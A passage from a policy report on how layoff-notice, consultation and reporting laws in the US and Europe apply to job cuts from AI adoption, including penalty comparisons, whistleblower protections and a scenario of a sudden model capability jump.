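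A company can comply by consulting employee representatives in confidence and then telling all its staff and the market at the same time. Lufthansa told investors how many administrative jobs it would cut before it had settled the details with employee representatives. Securities law may have required Lufthansa to make an announcement once it had decided on the number, but it did not forbid confidential talks beforehand.

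### What silence costs

The penalties for saying nothing vary enormously.

| Rule | What workers can get | What the state can impose |
|---|---|---|
| US WARN Act | Up to 60 days' back pay and benefits | Up to $500 a day for not telling local government |
| California layoff notices | Up to 60 days' back pay, plus medical costs that the employer's plan would have covered | Up to $500 a day |
| New York layoff notices | Up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, though the law requires 90 days' notice | Up to $500 a day |
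| New York's pending reporting bill | Nothing | Up to $500 a day, waived or reduced if the business complies within 90 days of being told |
| UK redundancy consultation | Up to 180 days' pay | An unlimited fine for not notifying the government |
| German redundancy rules | Void dismissals; up to 12 months' pay, or more for older long-serving staff, if the employer never tried to agree on a major change | Up to €10,000 for not informing the works council |
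| French redundancy rules | Reinstatement, or usually at least six months' pay, if the employer lacks an approved redundancy plan | A fine of €7,500 for obstructing the staff committee, or €37,500 for a company |

Under the federal and Californian laws, back pay also can't exceed half the number of days the person worked for the employer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes this limit but doesn't mention that it matters little in California, where the law covers only people employed for at least six of the past 12 months. Half of six months is already more than 60 days. The limit can matter under the federal act, which also entitles newer staff to notice.

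New York requires 90 days' notice but caps the pay owed for missing notice at 60 days. An employer that gives 30 days' notice therefore owes as much as one that gives none, although that first month of warning may be the one workers need most. Lawmakers could fix this by raising the cap to 90 days.

### When silence pays

Suppose a California employer lays off 100 people who each earn $1,000 a week, or $200 a working day. Sixty calendar days contain about 43 working days, so pay for the period is about $8,600 each, or $860,000 in total. Assume the work is worth what the employer pays for it, output falls by a third during notice, as it did in Sweden, and losing a lawsuit adds $200,000 in legal fees. These figures exclude benefits.

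| What the employer does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Gives notice while there is still work to do | $287,000 in lost output |
| Gives notice after AI has taken over the work | $860,000 in wages for little or no work |
| Sends people home with 60 days' pay | $860,000 |
| Says nothing, then pays everyone within three weeks | $860,000 |
| Says nothing and loses in court | About $1.09 million, including $30,000 in civil penalties |
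| Says nothing and nobody sues | $0 |

Most US courts count working days when they calculate back pay under the federal act, but the federal appeals court in Philadelphia counts calendar days, which would make the back pay $1.2 million.

Planning ahead is the cheapest lawful choice because workers can still do useful work after they get notice. But staying silent is cheaper on average if the chance of having to pay is below about 26 percent ($287,000 divided by $1.09 million). An employer that didn't plan ahead, and whose staff have nothing left to do, saves money by staying silent unless that chance is above 79 percent. GAO found no notice on file for about half of the closures that seemed to need one, so some employers may well have thought they were unlikely to have to pay.

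The daily fine barely affects the result because it adds at most $30,000 here, and California waives it if the employer pays its staff within three weeks of ordering the layoff. California's Labor Commissioner can examine an employer's records and issue a citation without waiting for a worker to sue, a power no agency has under the federal act. That power probably matters more than the fine because it makes the employer more likely to have to pay.

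Employers can also pay workers to give up their claims. If the employer offered everyone two weeks' pay to do so and everyone accepted, staying silent would cost $200,000, less than giving notice. The workers may not know they are giving up a claim worth $8,600. New Jersey's layoff law limits this by requiring official or court approval before a worker can waive the severance pay it guarantees.

A tougher New York bill, S8589-B, would make an employer that failed to give the required notice liable for the same 60 days' back pay. The text published by the New York State Senate also includes fines of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations, a public register of violators and five years without state grants, loans or tax incentives. Sixty days of maximum fines would total $600,000. With those fines added, the employer in the California example would gain from silence only if the chance of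 having to pay was below about 17 percent.

British employers had more reason to break the redundancy consultation rules before April 2026. An employer cutting 100 jobs must start consulting 45 days before the first person leaves. At the same wage, that costs at most $643,000, if nobody has work in the meantime. The maximum award for failing to consult was 90 days' pay, or $1.29 million, so an employer saved money by ignoring the law if its chance of losing was below 50 percent. The maximum is now 180 days' pay, or $2.57 million, which lowers the break-even chance to 25 percent.

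In March 2022, the ferry company P&O dismissed 786 seafarers without consulting anyone. Its chief executive told MPs that the company had knowingly broken the law because no union would have accepted the plan. It paid about £36.5 million in compensation, or roughly £46,000 a person. The higher maximum would make skipping consultation more expensive, but an employer that expected large enough savings might still do it.

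German law makes it harder for employers to calculate the cost of breaking the rules, because a serious mistake in the redundancy procedure can make the dismissals void. If a court ruled them void nine months after 100 people left, the employer could owe each person 39 weeks' pay, a total of $3.9 million, minus what they had earned elsewhere. It would then have to start the dismissals again. Workers normally have to sue within three weeks of receiving their dismissal letters, so the employer's cost depends on how many do.

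But the German penalty for hiding plans at an earlier stage is small. If Calder didn't tell its works council that it was planning to use the agent, it would be fined at most €10,000, and it would worry far more about the conciliation and court procedures. In France, the threat of a judge suspending the system is also much stronger than the fine. Delay is an effective penalty for an AI project because the more the employer expected to save, the more it loses by waiting.

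### Penalties for reports and false answers

Back pay suits a missing layoff notice but not a missing report, because no individual worker has lost a fixed number of days' notice. New York's reporting bill therefore relies on its daily fine. A business that never filed would owe up to $182,500 a year. That is about $20 per employee for Calder, which has 9,000 staff, but nearly $3,600 per employee for a business with 51. A fine per employee would be fairer, and large employers would notice it more.

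The 90-day period for correcting a violation also weakens the March 1 deadline. A business could ignore it, wait for the department to notice and file within 90 days of being told. The commissioner must then waive or reduce the fine. This leniency is sensible in the first year, when many businesses won't know about the duty, but the drafter should end it after that.

Misleading answers are harder to punish than missing ones. Lawmakers could treat a layoff notice that omits the required facts about AI as never sent, so the 60 days would start only when the employer corrected it. Employers would then risk back pay for honest mistakes, so the rule would need an exception. The federal draft's good-faith standard is one such exception. It would protect employers that reasonably estimate AI's share from challenges to the number, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive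 Federal AI Framework* (2026).

AI developers face much larger sums. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for later violations. The federal draft would also allow up to $1 million per violation, but would count each day separately. If these penalties applied to a capability notice withheld from January to June, about 150 days, the federal maximum would be about $150 million. Under SB 53, the maximum would be $1 million if a court treated the silence as one violation, or 0.01 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue.

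### Learning from the press

In October 2025, The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents showing that the company's robotics team expected to avoid more than 160,000 US hires by 2027 and aimed eventually to automate 75 percent of operations. Executives had told the board that automation could keep the US workforce from growing while sales doubled by 2033, avoiding more than 600,000 hires. A warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, with about 4,000 workers might need up to 1,200 fewer after it was refitted.

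Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and showed one team's view. It also pointed to its plans to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season. The figures were forecasts that Amazon may not meet.

Still, the people working at Stone Mountain learned of the forecast from a newspaper. They would have learned little from the rules on layoffs or the proposed reports. Nobody yet held most of the 600,000 jobs, so there was no one to notify, and New York's reporting bill counts only filled posts. If the warehouse shrank through normal turnover, Amazon would owe no layoff notice. A duty to forecast staffing when an employer approves an automation project would have covered both the unfilled jobs and the losses through turnover.

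The documents also included suggestions to describe the plans using "advanced technology" instead of "automation" and "cobot" instead of "robot". Amazon denied telling its executives to avoid the terms. Either way, a disclosure form should ask what work the system will do, whatever the employer calls it.

### Who can report a hidden plan

An employee who gives a staffing plan to a newspaper usually has little protection, because keeping such a plan secret is not illegal. EU trade secrets law protects workers who disclose secrets to their representatives, if the representatives need the information to do their job. A German handler who found Calder's spreadsheet could probably take it to the works council, but a handler in New York without a union would have nobody equivalent to tell.

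SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that any employee may report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, including a false statement in a developer's safety documents. Employees who work on managing serious risks may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The statute, published by FindLaw, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the complaints with directors every quarter.

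If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can also issue a temporary order while the case continues. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat to the developer than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000. LawAI calls that fine meagre for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

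These rules don't protect contractors, even though developers often hire them to test models. An employee who told California's labor department in January that an unreleased model could settle car claims would probably be unprotected too, because the developer would have broken no law by saying nothing. If the law required a capability notice, the employee would be reporting a violation.

According to Fisher Phillips, the federal draft would protect employees and contractors at any employer if they told regulators, law enforcement or Congress about a violation of federal law on developing, deploying or operating AI. Someone who lost their job for reporting could get it back, along with twice their lost pay, interest and compensation for other losses. Employers could not remove these rights through a contract or an arbitration agreement.

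A personnel manager who reported that a layoff notice had wrongly left out AI would probably be protected, because the draft would make the omission a violation. A manager who reported Calder's September spreadsheet would not be protected, because no federal duty would yet apply to it.

For three years, the draft would suspend state laws on developing AI models. If that included SB 53's whistleblower rules, employees of AI developers could lose their anonymous reporting channel. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft does not include one.

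On July 23, 2026, the draft's two main sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they developed from it. The announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists audits, incident reports and risk frameworks for the largest developers, but does not mention whistleblowers or layoffs. A separate 2025 whistleblower bill, reproduced by congress.wiki, would ban retaliation by anyone who pays a person for work, including contractors and subcontractors.

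## Testing the rules against a sudden capability jump

Calder's agent started work nine months after the model's release. Most of the rules on notice and consultation assume that employers plan at roughly that pace. After a sudden capability jump, an employer might start planning layoffs within a month of reading about a model.

### How sudden a jump can be

The best-measured jump is in hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

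It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. In curl, a code library that people and AI tools had already searched thoroughly, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Officials could easily have missed this jump. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on several tests, so they looked much the same on them. Some testers had also used an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version customers received was much stronger. A labour ministry that tested models on easy office tasks would also see similar scores from models of different ability.

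The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has followed the same ability through 2026. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time to break into that network. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two later OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run.

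*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". If the institute that designed the test misjudged how long it would last, an insurer is unlikely to predict any better when a model will be able to settle claims.

Hacking may be a poor guide to office work, however. A tester can easily check whether a model has broken into a network, and AI has improved fastest on work of this kind. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Claims work includes both kinds of task. It is easy to check whether a policy covered a windscreen on the day it broke, but much harder to judge whether a claimant is lying. A jump might therefore affect routine claims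 and leave the rest to people.

### How fast employers act on one

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast it affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. An insurer has to connect an agent to its claims records, check its errors and train people to supervise it. Their argument is plausible, but they don't estimate how long such changes take.

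Little data exists on how long firms take to go from buying an AI system to cutting staff. In Gallup's survey, the share of employees whose organisation had integrated AI tools rose by six points in a quarter. At that rate, integration would take more than two years to reach the remaining 53 percent, but an organisation counts as having integrated AI as soon as it has any AI tools.

Gupta and Kumar model the adoption of AI agents in five US technology regions as an S-shaped curve. If *k* is the growth rate, adoption takes ln(81)/*k* years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. That is about five years at their rate for the San Francisco Bay Area (0.85) and about nine at their rate for New York (0.48). It would take 18 years at the lowest rate they consider and two years at the highest. These rates are assumptions drawn from industry surveys and forecasts, and they describe all the employers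 in a region, so one firm could move much faster.

The organisations that received Mythos Preview moved fast. Epoch AI found that the number of serious software flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April, when the model arrived, and 262 percent above it in May. One user, Palo Alto Networks, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so some of the increase came from spending. These organisations could also look for flaws without reorganising anyone's job.

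An insurer starting from nothing seems unlikely to go from a model's release to layoffs in 60 days. This is more plausible for an insurer that already uses an agent for broken windscreen claims, because it could put a stronger model into a system its staff already know how to supervise.

### Sixty days from release to layoffs

Suppose a listed insurer has 1,200 claims staff at one site. A new model goes on sale on February 1, 2027 (day 0). On day 30, the directors decide to use it and plan to lay off 480 people on day 60. The table applies each set of rules to this site, assuming that the insurer obeys the rules, that it tells nobody before day 30, and that the two reporting bills have become law.

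| Rule | Who hears first, and when | First lawful departure | Notice each handler gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act | Union or staff, day 30 | Day 90 | 60 days |
| New York | Union or staff, day 30 | Day 120 | 90 days |
| California | Staff, day 30 | Day 90 | 60 days |
| EU redundancy rules | Representatives, day 30 | Day 90, if talks take 30 days | 30 days, or longer under national law |
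| German works council rights | Works council, day 30 | About day 180 | About 90 days |
| French staff committee rights | Committee, day 30 | As late as day 230 | About 60 days |
| Dockworkers' clause | Union, day 30 | Day 150, or after day 240 with arbitration | Whatever the union negotiates, after at least 120 days of talks |
| Federal quarterly report | Labor Department, day 179; public, day 209 | Day 60 | None |
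| New York yearly report | Labor department, day 394; public, day 514 | Day 60 | None |

The insurer could not meet its planned date under any of the notice or consultation rules. Federal notice for a layoff on day 60 was due on day 0, and New York's was due a month before any employer could buy the model. The insurer would have to wait, pay for the missing days of notice or claim an exception.

The reports fail this test because no official would read about the 480 layoffs until four months after they happened. The federal WARN Act barely passes. If the insurer cut 380 jobs instead of 480, it would be laying off less than a third of the site's workers and would not have to give federal notice. New York would still require 90 days' notice.

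The German figure assumes two months of talks and three months' notice, as in the earlier example with 100 handlers. The actual date could be much later, because the council can also delay the agent until it and the employer agree on how the agent monitors staff. The French committee can take two months to consider the new technology if it appoints an expert. French law also gives it up to four months to consider 250 or more redundancies. The labour administration then has up to three weeks to approve the redundancy plan, and most staff get two months' notice.

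The European rules delay layoffs for longer than the American ones, but handlers might not receive a letter until the talks end, though they would probably hear about the talks long before. The delay is also more useful, because on day 30 the insurer can lawfully only propose the cuts, not decide on them, and the council can ask what happened in the trials.

A bargained clause gives the union about as much time as French law gives the committee, but only if the insurer already has such a clause, because a union can't negotiate one in the 30 days between release and decision. The Las Vegas clause requires six months' notice, which would move the first change to about day 210.

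### Whether a new model counts as unforeseeable

The insurer's lawyers would probably consider the WARN Act's exception for unforeseeable business circumstances. No court appears to have ruled on whether a new AI model qualifies. The most useful precedent is *United Steel Workers of America Local 2660 v. United States Steel Corporation* (2012), a case from the federal appeals court in St. Louis about a sudden fall in demand for steel.

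In late November 2008, U.S. Steel decided to idle an iron ore plant in Minnesota. It sent the union a notice on December 3, and the first of 313 workers left four days later. The union argued that the company should have foreseen the layoffs by October 8, when the 60-day notice was due, because everyone knew about the financial crisis by then. But the company's furnace use had fallen from 92 percent of capacity in July to 46 percent in late November, below the 65 percent it needed to make a profit. The court applied much the same test as in the Eclipse Aviation case, found that the layoffs were not yet probable in October, and excused the short notice.

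The insurer could make a similar argument. On day 0, it had not tested the model, so layoffs were only a possibility. The release was sudden and outside its control, which is an important sign of an unforeseeable event under the regulations.

However, the release did not cause the layoffs. The insurer chose to use the model and could have started in June. HR Daily Advisor explains that Congress created the exception for business problems that develop too quickly for advance notice. U.S. Steel was trying to survive, while the insurer is trying to save money. Wollman contrasted U.S. Steel with a company that "secretly plotted for a long time" to move to Mexico. An insurer that had spent a year testing older models on claims would look more like that company.

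The insurer would also have to prove that a similar employer would not have expected the layoffs, which becomes harder as information about AI improves. If researchers had published a trend showing that models would be able to settle routine claims by September, a careful insurer would already have been preparing when a model did so seven months early, in February.

Timing is also a problem. Courts have allowed qualifying employers about a week to decide what to do before giving notice. If the insurer treats the release as the event that made layoffs necessary, it should have notified staff around day 7. If it argues that layoffs became probable only on day 30, after a month of its own tests, the event looks much less sudden. Even if a court accepted the later date, letters sent on day 37 would give handlers only 23 days' warning.

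The exception would probably not cover an insurer that adopts a new model to cut costs. It better fits firms harmed by others' use of the model. If a rival used the model to halve its prices and an insurer lost a third of its customers in a month, the insurer would not have chosen that loss, which would resemble the fall in demand for steel. An outside call centre whose main client switched to AI without warning would have an even stronger case for the exception. Workers at firms that AI hits indirectly could therefore get less notice than workers at the firm that adopted it.

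A drafter can settle the matter by stating that an employer's own decision to adopt a technology is never an unforeseeable circumstance. California's law doesn't need the clause because it has no exception for unforeseeable circumstances.

### The same cuts over two years

Now suppose the insurer makes the same decision on day 30 but spreads the 480 cuts over two years. Every 30 days, starting on day 60, it leaves nine vacancies unfilled and lays off 11 people. By day 750, when the last group leaves, it has cut 216 posts through vacancies and 264 through layoffs.

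| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act | Nothing, because 33 layoffs in 90 days is below 50 |
| New York | Nothing, because 33 layoffs is far below a third of the site |
| California | Nothing, because it counts only the 11 layoffs in each 30 days |
| EU redundancy rules | Talks in countries that count 20 dismissals over 90 days; none in Germany, where a site this size needs 30 in 30 days |
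| German works council rights | Information on the staffing plan from day 30, including the unfilled posts |
| French staff committee rights | Consultation before the agent starts, and on the redundancies, since 10 in 30 days is enough |
| Dockworkers' clause | A letter on day 30 covering all 480 posts |
| Federal quarterly report | First figures public on day 209, before 19 of the 24 monthly cuts |
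| New York yearly report | First figures public on day 514, before eight of the 24 monthly cuts |

The three American notice laws gave handlers 60 or 90 days' notice in the sudden case but require none here. The two reports, which were useless in the sudden case, now appear while most of the jobs still exist. But under New York's bill only officials would see the insurer's own figures, and neither report would state how many more jobs the insurer meant to cut.

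Rules that apply to the plan or the technology work for both sudden and slow job cuts. If the council or union learns of the plan on day 30 and is allowed to tell workers, a handler due to leave on day 750 could have almost two years to retrain. A country that relies on layoff notices also needs regular reports, because notices miss slow cuts and reports alone miss sudden ones.

### Filing a plan in advance

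The insurer in the sudden case spent 30 days deciding what to do. A law could require large employers to do some of that thinking earlier by filing a standing plan each year. The plan would state how many people do each main kind of work, what the employer would do if AI could handle most of it, and whom it would tell first. For its claims department, the insurer might offer to move 150 handlers to disputed claims, retrain 100 and spread the remaining job cuts over at least six months.

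On day 0, the union or council could open that plan and start asking questions about it. The ministry could add up the plans for a town before anyone had made a decision. Each plan would be less alarming than a layoff notice because it would describe a hypothetical case.

Employers could easily fill such plans with vague promises, though. The WARN Act would give them an extra reason to do so, because a detailed plan for a model that settles claims would be good evidence that the employer had foreseen such a model. Removing the unforeseeable-circumstances exception for layoffs caused by an employer's own technology, as California in effect does, would remove that reason.

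A standing plan also could not replace a layoff notice, because federal rules don't accept routine warnings. The Code of Federal Regulations' *When may notice be extended?* (2013) also covers postponed layoffs. If the delay is under 60 days, the employer must send a further notice with the new date and the reasons. If it is 60 days or more, the employer must give a new notice that meets all the usual requirements, including 60 days' warning. Without this rule, an employer unsure about its AI trials could warn everyone at the start and then lay people off whenever it liked. A drafter should keep the rule and treat the standing plan as a separate document.

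### Starting the duty when a model is released

When a model that can settle claims is released, a law could give employers with many claims handlers 14 days to tell them whether the company is testing it. The release date is public, so an employer couldn't dispute it as it can dispute when planning began. In the sudden case, handlers would hear on day 14 instead of day 30. The gain is modest, but they would know about the trial before the directors decided.

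The drafter has to limit which model releases trigger the duty to respond. If 5,000 employers had to respond to 10 new models a year, the ministry would receive 50,000 answers, and most of them would be "no". The duty could apply only when a model scores above a threshold on the ministry's own set of work tasks. Those tasks must be hard enough to leave room above the best current score, or they will fail to show a jump, as some cybersecurity tests did in April.

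Basing the duty on the developer's capability notice would gain much more time. Suppose the developer finished the model 90 days before releasing it and had to notify the ministry within 30 days. The ministry would know by day −60, 120 days before the planned layoffs. It could not tell which insurers would buy the model, but it could ask insurers for their standing plans.

Relying on release dates alone would still miss some changes, because the insurer may rent its agent from a software company that replaces the underlying model without announcing it. The staffing forecast suggested earlier would help because it depends on when a system first takes on live work rather than when the model was released.

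### Paying people for the missing days

Pay in place of notice suits a sudden capability jump because an employer can be required to pay it even when it had no time to warn workers. According to National Law Review, the WARN Act doesn't specifically provide for such payments, but they cancel out the damages an employee could claim. At $1,000 a week, the insurer would owe its 480 handlers about $2.1 million for the 30 days of federal notice it missed. Cutting their jobs would save about $25 million a year in wages, so it could easily afford to pay.

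In Sweden, extra notice helped people who lost their jobs more than extra severance pay did. But if a jump hit every insurer at once, handlers would gain less from searching while still employed, because few insurers would be hiring, and they might need an income during months of retraining. Severance pay may then be worth nearly as much to them as notice.

An employer that pays staff to leave at once should still have to tell the ministry, and do so on the day it decides, so that advisers can meet the staff before they go. California already has part of this. Under GovBuddy's text of SB 951, an employer that chooses to arrange help for laid-off staff must do so within 30 days of the notice. If the insurer gave notice on day 30, help would be in place by day 60, a month before the layoffs could lawfully take effect. If it paid everyone to leave on day 30, that deadline would fall a month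 after they had gone.

### Benefits that start without a new law

Every other remedy depends on someone giving a warning or paying for not giving one. Unemployment benefits can help people who got no warning, if the rules for extending them are already in place. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. People who lost their jobs to technological change could also receive up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained.

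Wyden's bill is one of a series of recent bills on AI and jobs, many of which would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. The bill's automatic extension fits GovAI's advice to design policies that can expand with AI's effects.

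However, the 8.5 percent threshold would not help the insurer's staff. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so even 300,000 extra unemployed people would raise the national rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. A jump could eliminate most jobs in one occupation without triggering the extension. Lawmakers could add a second trigger based on a single occupation, such as new benefit claims from claims handlers doubling within three months. States would need to record claimants' occupations quickly and consistently for that to work.

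The retraining support has no such threshold, but somebody has to decide whether each person lost their job to technology, which raises the attribution problem again. The office that lost 100 jobs to AI and falling demand could not sensibly support 40 of those people and turn away the other 60. Congress could avoid the question by covering everyone in a large layoff, as California could have done with the right of first bid. The 11 people the insurer lays off each month in the slower version would then get no support, unless the law also covered anyone from an occupation that had passed its own trigger.
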